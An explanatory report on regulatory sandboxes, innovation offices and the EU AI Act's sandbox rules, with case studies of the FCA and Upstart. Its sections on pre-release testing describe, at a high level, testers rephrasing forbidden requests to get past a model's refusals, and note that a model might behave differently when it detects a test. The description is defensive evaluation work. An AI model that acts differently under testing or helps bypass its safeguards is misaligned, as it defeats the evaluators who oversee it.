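# Regulatory sandboxes and supervised pre-release testing of advanced AI systems

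## What regulatory sandboxes, innovation offices and pre-release testing are

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision and an agreed plan. Financial regulators borrowed the word from programmers, who try out code in an enclosed environment where it cannot damage the wider system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016, and authorities in fields such as telecommunications, transport and data protection later adapted the idea. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a worldwide survey, counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology as of January 2025, including 31 national schemes meant to foster AI. Many regulators also run an innovation office, which answers firms' questions about the rules and gives them guidance but does not run trials.

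Pre-release testing means examining an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer makes the model available. The government agencies that do this work in the United States and Britain call it pre-deployment evaluation. It shares some terms with sandboxes but few methods, and it has a different origin. Sandboxes grew out of consumer finance, where the usual worry is that a customer ends up with a bad product, while pre-release testing grew out of the worry that a sufficiently capable model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon.

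### What a regulator can offer a firm

A firm's product may resemble an activity that the law covers but not fit the existing rules, which were written for a different kind of business. The firm cannot tell whether it needs a licence, or how a machine could perform a duty meant for a person. The regulator can respond with advice, a supervised trial, or relief from the rule causing the problem.

Innovation offices advise firms. An office can start with two or three staff and little more than a telephone number and some office hours, according to UNSGSA and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a study by a United Nations working group and a Cambridge research centre. In Britain, the FCA's *Innovation Pathways* service gives a firm a case manager, meetings about the licensing process, and "informal steers" from specialists on whether a given rule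 applies to it. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page warns that a firm follows a steer at its own risk, that the FCA's senior managers may not have considered it, and that the FCA reserves the right to change its mind.

In a supervised trial, the firm serves real customers while the regulator watches. The firm still receives advice during the trial, and the FCA can also issue individual guidance on how it would interpret its requirements for that specific test.

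Relief from a rule takes two main forms. A waiver exempts a firm from a named rule, or modifies the rule for that firm, for a limited time. In a no-action letter, a regulator states that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described activity. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules for a test but cannot waive national or international law. It issues its version of the no-action letter only where neither guidance nor a waiver is possible. The letter lasts only as long as the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, and does not change the firm's liability to consumers.

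Most firms probably need only the advice. UNSGSA and CCAF, who interviewed staff at more than 40 regulators and other experts, concluded that regulators can settle most of the questions behind sandbox tests without a live trial. At that time, one innovation office in the Netherlands had answered questions from around 600 firms, while all the world's sandboxes together had taken in around 100. The comparison somewhat overstates the innovation office's share of the work, since it counts a short exchange about licensing the same as a six-month trial. More recent British figures show a smaller gap in the same direction. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports 194 applications for 2025, split almost evenly between its advice service, Innovation Pathways, and its sandbox. The FCA accepted 31% of applicants to Innovation Pathways, or about thirty firms, and 13% of applicants to the sandbox, or about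 a dozen.

### How a sandbox project runs

The FCA's procedure is fairly typical. A firm applies with a description of the product, an explanation of why it needs a live test, and a draft testing plan. The FCA's 2022 guide lists five criteria: the product must fall within the regulator's remit, be a genuine innovation, benefit consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready for testing, which generally means that the firm has already built a version of it. The guide rules out some activities because of their complexity, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance.

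The sandbox team screens each application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior FCA staff then decides within a further eight to twelve weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* page. A firm that fails the first screening gets no detailed feedback, and the FCA has no appeal process. The FCA rejects many applicants because what they offer is no longer new. It often turns away "buy now, pay later" lenders, for example, because that business has become conventional.

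An accepted firm then has about four weeks to settle the plan with a case officer. The plan states what the test should establish and how the firm will measure success, and it limits the test's duration and the number or type of customers. It should also include safeguards for those customers, such as clear warnings and a way to compensate them. Finally, it should include stopping conditions, which are results that require the firm to pause or end the test. These work best when both sides agree on them before the firm has customers and revenue to lose. Under the EU AI Act, the authority can itself suspend a test when it finds a significant risk that the firm cannot reduce.

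If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm also needs a licence before the trial begins. The FCA grants a restricted licence that permits only the agreed test. The trial normally lasts around six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of AI sandboxes, *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, lists trials of three months to two years at other authorities.

When a firm leaves the FCA's sandbox, it has three months to send the regulator a final report on the results. It can apply to have the restrictions lifted, change the product or drop it. Under the EU AI Act, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did and learned. The regulator may also find that a rule needs explaining or changing. UNSGSA and CCAF distinguish product-testing sandboxes, whose main output is a product on the market, from policy-testing sandboxes, whose main output is a decision to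 revise, cancel or keep a rule. Singapore's central bank is their leading example of policy testing. Most sandboxes do some of both.

### What each side gains and gives up

Hodge (2026), in *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, collected the views of lawyers and technology executives on what firms gain and give up by joining a sandbox. The firm learns how the regulator reads the rules while the product is still easy to change, gathers data from real users, and may reassure investors. It also opens its technology and internal processes to scrutiny, spends staff time on plans and reports, and creates records that someone may later use against it. It gets no certificate of approval, and Austrian law forbids firms to present participation as a seal of quality. Participants in the EU's sandboxes also remain liable for harm they cause to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes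 Work?* notes that this may put some developers off.

How much the firm gains is uncertain. One of Hodge's interviewees, the Austrian lawyer Daniela Birnbauer, knew of no public quantitative evidence that participants do better than similar firms in revenue, survival or growth. The Regulatory Review, however, cites a major study in which entrants to the British sandbox raised significantly more capital than comparable firms. The two statements are compatible, because capital raised measures investors' confidence and is weak evidence of whether the product served its customers well.

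The main benefit of a trial for regulators is that they learn how a product works by watching it in use. More than half of the regulators who spoke to UNSGSA and CCAF admitted privately that they found it hard to understand financial technology well enough to make sound policy. But a trial takes a good deal of staff time for a few firms, and regulators have the awkward job of choosing them. They also risk their reputation, since the public may mistake admission for approval despite any disclaimer. Customers in the trial bear some risk too, because nobody yet fully knows the product's faults.

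### Sandboxes that help with the rules and sandboxes that suspend them

People use the word "sandbox" for two different arrangements. In a compliance-assisting sandbox, the law stays as it is and the authority helps the firm comply with it. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, ran such a project with France Travail, the public employment service, which was developing a generative AI tool for jobseekers. European law requires an organisation to process no more personal data than it needs, but chatbot users tend to type in whatever comes to mind. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data, along with filters for terms related to sensitive matters.

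In a rule-suspending sandbox, the authority waives or relaxes a legal requirement during the trial. Utah's AI office, for instance, can exempt a firm from state rules or cap its fines for up to two years. An authority can only grant relief within its own power, so a Utah exemption does not protect a firm from California or federal law.

The difference affects what a successful trial can show. A compliance-assisting trial gives the firm some evidence that its product can meet existing law. A rule-suspending trial gives the legislature some evidence about whether people need the rule, provided that the conditions of the trial did not replace the protection the rule gave. The FCA's sandbox mostly assists compliance. The FCA insists that the sandbox is not exempt from regulation, although it can waive some of its own rules within it.

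### Models, systems and pre-release testing

An AI sandbox normally deals with an AI system, while pre-release testing deals mainly with the AI model. The model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a reply. The system is the product built on the model, including its interface, tools and safeguards. Thousands of systems, from a tutoring app to a bank's help desk, can use the same model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

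Testers find out what a model can do by giving it tasks in fields where skilled help could cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. They may ask the developer for a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide an ability. They also give the model tools and try many approaches, since a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one. A success shows that the ability exists, but testers who don't find it may only have run out of time or ideas.

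Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and they need separate tests. Testers act as attackers, disguise or rephrase forbidden requests, and record how much skill and effort it takes to get an answer.

A sandbox trial helps to establish whether a product can be lawful and safe in a given setting, and the trial plan controls much of that setting. Pre-release testing examines the worst a model could do in anyone's hands, including those of people who would never sign up for a trial. Ordinary performance matters a great deal in a sandbox, but when testers assess safeguards, one reliable way to bypass a model's refusals can matter more than a thousand correct refusals.

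Some schemes have features of both sandboxes and pre-release testing. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox brings together model developers, app makers and outside testers to develop common evaluation methods, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. However, a shared set of baseline tests is less thorough than an intensive search for the most harmful things a particular model can do.

### An example: a mortgage chatbot

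Suppose a British bank wants to offer a chatbot that asks customers about their income, debts and plans, then recommends a mortgage. The bank licenses a general-purpose model from a developer and adds instructions, a link to its list of mortgages, and a filter against off-topic replies. The FCA has dealt with real cases much like this one.

The bank might first ask the innovation office where general information ends and regulated advice begins. The FCA gives investment firms informal steers on that boundary, and the Australian company moneyGPS used one to settle the scope of its digital guidance service before entering the British market. The bank might learn that a chatbot that lists mortgages and interest rates gives information, while one that recommends a particular mortgage to a customer probably gives advice. The bank would then know which rules to read, but not whether the chatbot's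 advice is good.

The bank could apply to the sandbox for that, as Count Finance did with an app for fully automated savings and investment advice. The FCA used that test to examine the algorithm's performance and the firm's internal controls. The bank might limit its trial to 500 customers over six months, have a human adviser check every recommendation before the customer acts on it, and stop the trial if the adviser overrules the chatbot more often than an agreed rate.

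Such a trial would catch common errors and miss rare ones. If none of the 500 customers received harmful advice, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* independent cases without a failure is approximately 3/*n*. At that rate, 600 of 100,000 later customers would receive harmful advice. The calculation also assumes that later customers resemble the volunteers and that the chatbot stays the same.

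The FCA could grant relief if one of its rules made the product impossible. For example, a rule might require everyone who recommends a mortgage to hold a professional qualification, which a chatbot cannot obtain. The FCA could waive the rule for the trial if a qualified employee takes responsibility for each recommendation. If it could not grant a waiver, it might promise in a letter to take no disciplinary action, but a customer could still sue the bank over a ruinous mortgage.

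The FCA would not learn from this trial whether the same model, without the bank's instructions and filter, could help a criminal write malicious software. Nor would it learn how easily a skilled user could get the model to answer requests it normally refuses, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The bank probably wouldn't know either, since it did not train the model and may see only its replies. If the developer replaced the model with a new version a month after the trial, the bank would have to test its chatbot's advice again, and the questions about misuse would arise again for every other product that runs on the model.

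## Financial regulators: the first sandbox in Britain and an AI lender in the United States

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up an innovation office, Project Innovate, in 2014. Demand for the office's advice led the FCA to consider live trials as well. In November 2015 the FCA sent the Treasury a feasibility report proposing a sandbox, which opened to applicants in June 2016.

The FCA justified the sandbox as a way to meet its legal objective of promoting effective competition in the interests of consumers. It hoped that new products would reach the market sooner and that firms would raise money more easily once investors understood the firms' regulatory position. It also expected firms to test more products and build in consumer protection from the start. Researchers have since studied the sandbox's effect on fundraising closely, but they have hardly studied its effect on consumer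 protection.

### The first two cohorts

At first the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. It already used the five entry criteria listed in its later guide, from genuine innovation to readiness for testing. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two cohorts. Of the 146 firms that applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those had run or were running a test by October 2017. The other nine never started, some because they could not secure a partner they needed.

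The FCA gave a completion rate only for the first cohort, in which 75% of the accepted firms finished their tests. About 90% of the firms that finished were moving towards a wider launch, and around a third of the firms that tested had changed their business model significantly as a result. One firm used its exit plan to end its test early because too few customers wanted the product.

The FCA accepted 34% of applicants in that first year. According to the ScaleUp Institute, which promotes growing businesses, it had later accepted more than 200 firms from over 630 applications, roughly the same share. The 13% acceptance rate for 2025 looks strict by comparison. The FCA dropped the cohorts in 2021 and now takes applications at any time.

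Most early participants were start-ups without a licence, so the FCA used restricted authorisation, the test-only licence, more than guidance, waivers or no-action letters. Most firms that received a test-only licence later obtained a full one.

Restricted authorisation did not help every firm. Many firms that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves could not meet the initial requirements for an insurer, even for a small test, though they could act as intermediaries while an established insurer carried the risk. Other firms could not open a bank account, especially those using distributed ledgers, the shared transaction records behind digital currencies. The FCA was concerned that banks appeared to be issuing blanket refusals, but admission to the sandbox did not oblige any bank to accept a participant as a customer.

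Small firms also struggled to find people to test on. Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), a survey with the industry body Innovate Finance, recorded the same complaint and found that participants wanted more clarity about how a firm leaves the sandbox. They were otherwise broadly supportive.

### How the FCA protected customers during tests

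Every firm had to plan how to close its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA then added safeguards to suit each product. One firm promised home movers that it would sell their property within 90 days or lend them 95% of its market value interest-free. If several sales had fallen through at once, the firm might have run out of money, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover the loans.

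Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. In one test, transfers from sterling to South African rand all arrived within an hour, at rates that beat the best alternative by 5% to 50%. The money could be lost on the way, so in many of these tests the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund.

Automated financial advice posed a problem closer to those of today's AI systems, because a customer may act on a bad recommendation before anyone notices it. One firm wanted to test the whole process without human intervention. Its customers received their reports automatically, with an instruction not to act on them until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A qualified adviser checked each report before the second message was sent. This let the firm observe its algorithm working at full speed while customers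 waited for the adviser's decision.

The FCA reported that all the tests had kept to its standard safeguards. This is evidence that firms followed the procedure, but it doesn't show whether customers were better or worse off. One test in the 2017 report provided stronger evidence. A large firm and a technology company tested a tool that found spare money in customers' current accounts and suggested moving it into savings, and its users saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. The FCA did not give similar comparisons for most of the other tests, or overall figures for complaints or losses. It also thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competition.

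### Did entering the sandbox help firms raise money?

The main study of the sandbox's effects is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and a French university. It used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, to follow firms from early 2014 to mid-2019. The database included 106 of the 118 firms in the first five cohorts, and 56 remained after the economists removed large companies and firms with incomplete records.

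A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because young firms tend to raise more money as they grow and investment in financial technology has its own booms and slumps. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later cohort. In simplified form, their model is:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × (after entry) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

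The firm effect removes anything constant about a firm, such as its founder's talent, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all firms at once. β then measures the extra money a firm raised after entry, relative to firms still waiting to enter.

Funds raised increased by an estimated 15% or so. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about half, from an average of 6.1%. The effect faded after around two years. Cornelli and colleagues translate the 15% into $700,000 by applying it to an average deal of $4.7 million, but a few very large deals pull that average up, so a typical participant probably gained less. Because firms raised nothing in most quarters, the 15% also combines more frequent fundraising with larger rounds. The result held up in statistical models designed for data with many zeros.

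Firms in the sandbox might have raised the extra money without it, because the FCA picks firms that it considers innovative and ready to test, and investors like such firms too. Cornelli and colleagues accept that entry is not random. Their main answer is the comparison with later cohorts, which the FCA also selected. They found that earlier and later entrants were similar in most observable characteristics and had followed the same fundraising trend before entry.

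They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered, using age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender. The estimate was again about 15%. This comparison protects less against selection than the first, because two firms can match on all those characteristics while one has a much better product. Neither comparison fully deals with timing. A firm may apply to the sandbox just when it has a working product and is about to look for investors, and its fundraising would then rise around the time of entry even if the sandbox contributed nothing.

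Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different result with similar data. They examined whether sandbox firms were better than other firms from the start or improved after entry, two effects that a study of this kind can confuse. Sandbox firms were about 4.6 percentage points more likely than matched firms to raise money in a given quarter, but they were no more likely to do so after entry than before. They concluded that the sandbox mattered more for selecting good firms than for giving them momentum. They got much the same result when they compared early entrants with later ones, the main method used by Cornelli and colleagues.

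The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues' fundraising sample had only 38 sandbox firms. They estimated a fall of 1.4 percentage points after entry, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate, a rise of 3.1 points, is well inside that range. The smaller study therefore doesn't confirm the effect, but it gives little reason to rule it out. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how each team controlled for firms' characteristics.

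Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money a year later. They think this is because competitors can copy a regulatory solution. For example, when the FCA let an early crowdfunding platform check its investors' knowledge with online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms knew they could probably do the same. If so, a study that only compares participants with their rivals will miss some of the benefit.

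### Why investment is weak evidence of consumer safety

Investors fund firms that they expect to earn them a return, and a lender that hides its charges may earn them more than an honest one, at least until the regulator catches it. Investment can therefore rise whether customers gain or lose. To learn about safety, a researcher would need to compare complaints, bad advice and financial losses from sandboxed products with those from similar products that never went through a sandbox.

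The timing of the investment supports the same conclusion. Cornelli and colleagues found the strongest effects in the first two quarters after entry, when a six-month test would still be under way. Many investors must therefore have committed their money before the firm sent the FCA its final report, so they cannot have been responding to the finished test.

Cornelli and colleagues think that investors treated admission as a sign of quality and of the firm's ability to meet the rules. The results fit this explanation. The effect was larger for young and small firms, which outsiders find hard to judge, and after entry firms attracted more first-time investors and more investors from the United States. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less. Admission may reassure customers too, though they are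 less able than professional investors to check whether the product deserves their confidence.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports that participants were more likely than comparable firms to remain in business and filed substantially more patents. Survival and patents are better signs of a working business than one round of investment, but they still measure how the firms did. In their earlier paper, Cornelli and colleagues said they could not yet evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability.

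### Could an innovation office do the same work for less?

The UNSGSA and CCAF study measured the resources that sandboxes require, mainly in staff time. In one developing country, the design stage had taken 18 months by the time of the interviews. It required about six days each from 10 to 15 senior managers, plus a three-day workshop for around 18 staff. That comes to roughly 115 to 145 working days before any firms were admitted, not counting the public consultation. The study found that the design stage typically took at least six months even in advanced economies.

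Running costs varied widely. One regulator had the equivalent of ten full-time staff on its sandbox, while another had one employee and achieved correspondingly little. Almost two-thirds of the regulators in the study had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Around a quarter had apparently launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted one. Some of them may have done so to keep up with other countries.

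Singapore provides the best evidence that advice can replace trials. Its central bank gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Only 40 applied, and about 30 of those later withdrew or learned that they could go ahead without a sandbox, so perhaps ten needed the full procedure. An innovation office can also influence how a regulator interprets or explains its rules. The Dutch financial markets authority changed its interpretation of some rules and clarified others after talking with firms that had contacted its innovation office.

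A company can learn what the law requires by telephone, but a regulator may need a trial to find out whether an alternative works. Malaysian law used to require companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open an account online, especially in rural areas. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, check identities remotely under supervision. The trial went well, and the central bank changed the rule to let all money-transfer companies identify customers by "selfie" and other remote methods.

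UNSGSA and CCAF also argue against relying on sandboxes because a lighter licence for small, low-risk firms helps every such firm, while a sandbox helps only the few it admits. Their case is strong on cost and on the number of firms reached. But it rests mostly on interviews with regulators, and they had no data on whether customers fared better with firms that received advice than with firms that ran trials. Some firms also found the innovation office they dealt with of little use because its staff did not understand the technology.

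### The FCA's schemes for AI

The FCA has since added two schemes for firms that want to use AI. In June 2025 it announced the Supercharged Sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia, which gives firms that are still experimenting access to computing power, AI software, data and technical advice. The scheme builds on an older "digital sandbox", in which firms test ideas on data instead of on customers. More than 98 companies have been admitted to the digital sandbox, according to the ScaleUp Institute. Testing on data carries little risk for consumers, but it cannot show how they will react to the product. The Supercharged Sandbox mainly helps firms that lack resources, whereas the 2016 sandbox addressed uncertainty about the rules.

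AI Live Testing, which the FCA proposed in April 2025, is closer to the original idea. It takes firms whose AI systems are ready for real use, and the FCA and a technical contractor, Advai, help them decide how to test and monitor those systems. In December 2025 the FCA named the first group, which included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and it planned a second for 2026. Unlike the start-ups of 2016, a large bank already has a licence and customers to test on, so the scheme offers it less permission and more advice on how to judge whether an AI system works properly.

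At that point the FCA had published the design of AI Live Testing and firms' comments on the proposal, but the tests had just begun and there were no results. The best example of a financial regulator supervising one AI system over a longer period comes from the United States.

### Upstart and its no-action letter

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning model decides who gets a loan and at what price. The model used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. This may help a young person with a good job and little history of borrowing. It also carries a legal risk, because American law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex or age. Education and employment differ among those groups, so a model that uses this information can disadvantage one group even without race or sex as a variable.

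In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects borrowers, gave Upstart its first no-action letter. The letter concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It applied only to Upstart and would expire after three years. *New From the CFPB*, a newsletter from the law firm Manatt, says that in return Upstart had to tell the agency about the loan applications it received, how it decided which to approve, and how it would limit the risk to consumers. It also had to supply data on whether its approach expanded access to credit. PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network* adds that Upstart had to send lending and compliance data regularly.

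The arrangement resembled a sandbox because the regulator offered protection and received information. But it covered a commercial business without an FCA test's low limits on customer numbers. By the time the arrangement ended, Upstart had originated over $25 billion in loans since its founding, the vast majority of them automatically, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Requested by Upstart, the CFPB Terminates its No-Action Letter*.

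The CFPB reported in August 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and that the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Upstart produced these figures itself, under a plan agreed with the agency, by comparing its model with a hypothetical one that used conventional credit data and no machine learning. The CFPB also said the results showed no disparities by race, sex or age that required further analysis under the plan.

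These figures are more informative than the funding studies because they concern what happened to borrowers, but they have two weaknesses. First, the comparison depends on how the company builds the hypothetical model, and a poor one will make the real system look better than it is. Second, an approval is good for a borrower only if the borrower can repay, so a full assessment would also need to compare defaults among the additional people who got loans.

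The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020. The agency later explained that the letter, while in force, protected Upstart from being charged with breaking fair lending law over its underwriting algorithm. One condition was that Upstart notify the agency before making significant changes to the model.

That condition led to the end of the arrangement. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a large number of new variables to the model. The agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart responded by applying to have the letter expire early, on 30 May, so that it could make its changes promptly, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), which summarises the agency's order. The CFPB treated the application as a request for termination and announced the termination on 8 June.

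Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change. This concern is reasonable because a model trained on borrowers from a time of low inflation may misjudge who can repay when prices rise quickly, and each week of delay means more loans on outdated terms. Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reports that the company also cited changing priorities at the agency. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) says more directly that Upstart wanted to change its models without additional review.

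Upstart was prepared to give the CFPB little time for a review, as it wanted the letter to expire only 47 days after its notice. The data that the agency had collected since 2017 described earlier versions of the model and could not show how the new variables would affect different groups of applicants. The agency therefore needed to review the model again, but Upstart could leave the arrangement instead. The order does not establish that the new variables were unfair, or that a longer review would have found a problem.

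By leaving, Upstart gave up its protection but remained subject to the same law on discrimination. The CFPB could still investigate the company and bring a case. But it no longer received the advance notice of changes that the letter had required, so it would have to find any discrimination in the new model after people had already applied for loans.

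## The European Union's AI sandboxes: what the law offers and withholds

The CFPB negotiated its arrangement with a single lender, whereas the European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, requires every member state to provide a sandbox. Firms can choose whether to apply.

Most of the Act's requirements concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, judge whether someone can repay a loan, or serve as a safety component in a medical device. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and markets it under its own name, must control the system's risks, check the data behind it, keep records and make sure that people can oversee it. These duties are broadly worded, so a company with a new product may not know what they require, and the sandboxes exist to help it find out.

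Articles 57 to 61 of the Act contain the basic rules. Articles 57 and 58 cover the sandboxes, Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data in them, and Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world testing outside them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of these rules in July 2026. On 10 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which adds detail, including on selection and fees. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the purpose of the articles.

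### The deadline for national sandboxes

Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, as FARI's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025), a Brussels study of the new sandboxes, noted. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, moved it to 2 August 2027. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that lawmakers hurried the Omnibus through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. Technical standards and many of the national authorities that had to apply the Act were late.

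The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and the recruitment requirements would have started on the same day, so most firms would have had no chance to prepare in a sandbox.

The new timetable gives them four months, which is still short. If an authority takes the full three months the Act allows for a decision, a firm that applies on 2 August 2027 will enter the sandbox about a month before the requirements take effect. A maker of medical devices has a year. Countries can give firms more time by opening their sandboxes early, as Spain did with a pilot, and the implementing regulation encourages pilot projects even before a country has formally named its authorities. Several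 countries may also share one sandbox, provided each gets an equivalent level of coverage.

### One project, from application to exit report

Suppose a Portuguese company with 40 employees has built a tool that reads a hospital's applications for nursing jobs and ranks the candidates. The tool runs on a general-purpose model licensed from an American developer. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

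Any company that provides or plans to provide an AI system covered by the Act may apply. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the implementing regulation, an applicant must show that its system is not yet on the market, or has changed so much that it needs a new examination. The Act also lets a provider apply with a customer, so the company could apply with the hospital.

The authority then assesses the application against EU-wide criteria. It considers the legal or practical problem the project raises, how much the authority and the sector could learn from it, whether it serves the public interest, and how mature and innovative it is. A project can count as innovative if it uses a familiar technology in a new field or complies with the law in a new way. Even if the tool's ranking method is ordinary, the company could point to a new technique for detecting whether the tool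 disadvantages nurses who trained abroad.

Authorities may add their own criteria if they can justify them. They may also temporarily favour particular sectors and limit the number of projects to what their staff can handle. The FCA's criteria focus on the benefit to consumers and the firm's need for a test, while the EU's give more weight to what the regulator will learn.

Article 58 requires authorities to answer applications within three months, about as long as the FCA takes. A rejected company can appeal, unlike an applicant to the FCA. According to the recitals on Europalov's page, the appeal procedure should let the company put its case and see its file, and should require the authority to give reasons.

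Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover, take part for free unless the project causes exceptional costs. The authority must warn them of those costs in advance. SMEs also have priority over larger applicants. The authority may charge a larger company the actual cost of its services.

The company and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan, which resembles the FCA's testing plan but also specifies the help the authority will give. The Act sets no fixed length for a project. The period must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. Because the tool handles personal data, the data-protection authority must help supervise that processing. The sandbox authority may also refer the company to EU-supported testing centres.

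The plan might begin with old applications, on which the company could compare the tool's rankings with the hospital's past decisions and check whether equally qualified people from different groups receive similar ranks. To check for bias by ethnic origin or disability, the company needs sensitive data that European law normally forbids it to process. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, makes an exception when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

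Unlike Article 4a, which also applies outside sandboxes, Article 59 applies only to sandbox participants. It lets them reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if their system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport safety or public services. For example, a developer could use a hospital's old scans to train a system that detects disease. The recruitment tool probably would not qualify.

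The project could then move on to live applications. Since the Omnibus, the sandbox plan must include the plan for any real-world testing, which saves the company a separate procedure. The authority and the company must agree on safeguards. The conditions that Articles 60 and 61 set for tests outside a sandbox suggest what these might be. Under those articles, job applicants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, competent people must oversee the test, and the hospital must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. A test outside a sandbox may last six months, with a possible extension of another six.

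If the tool keeps ranking nurses too low because they took time off to raise children, the company must correct this. If it cannot, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation. The authority must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI.

When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report and, if the company asks, provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. Article 57, which Prighter reproduces, lets the Commission see the exit report only if the company agrees, and allows publication only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree.

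This confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank with the authority, but it limits what others can learn. Companies with poor results have the most reason to refuse publication, so the published reports may make the sandboxes look more successful than they are.

### What the company gets and does not get

The main benefit is guidance. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the sandbox as a place to examine new and complex legal questions so that a system complies with the AI Act and other applicable law before it reaches the market. The Portuguese company might learn how the authority expects a hospital to oversee the rankings, or what evidence of fairness the authority would accept.

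The second benefit is protection from fines. If the company keeps to the plan and the conditions of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. The protection also covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them were actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The wording leaves some doubt about how far the protection continues after the company leaves the sandbox and starts selling the tool.

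The legal protection that a sandbox offers does not cover compensation, so a nurse whom an AI tool wrongly rejects during a sandbox trial can still sue for her loss. The authorities also keep their powers to order corrections or stop the test.

The company does not leave the sandbox with an approval or a presumption of conformity. The Act gives that presumption to companies that follow official European standards, which means an authority assumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A sandbox participant still has to demonstrate compliance through the usual conformity assessment.

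The exit report can help with this assessment. The authorities that police products on sale, and the outside bodies that assess some products beforehand, must take it "positively into account" to speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent". But the makers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems such as remote face recognition are the only ones on that list that currently involve an outside assessor. The Portuguese company would have no assessor to persuade, so the report would mainly be useful if an authority later investigated the tool, or if a hospital wanted to know how the company had tested it.

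### Is this enough to attract firms?

Ahern, in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three challenges for the sandboxes: the authorities' capacity, coordination between countries, and attractiveness to providers. In return for its time and openness, a company gets advice that it may be able to get elsewhere, since Article 70 lets national authorities guide companies, particularly SMEs, outside a sandbox.

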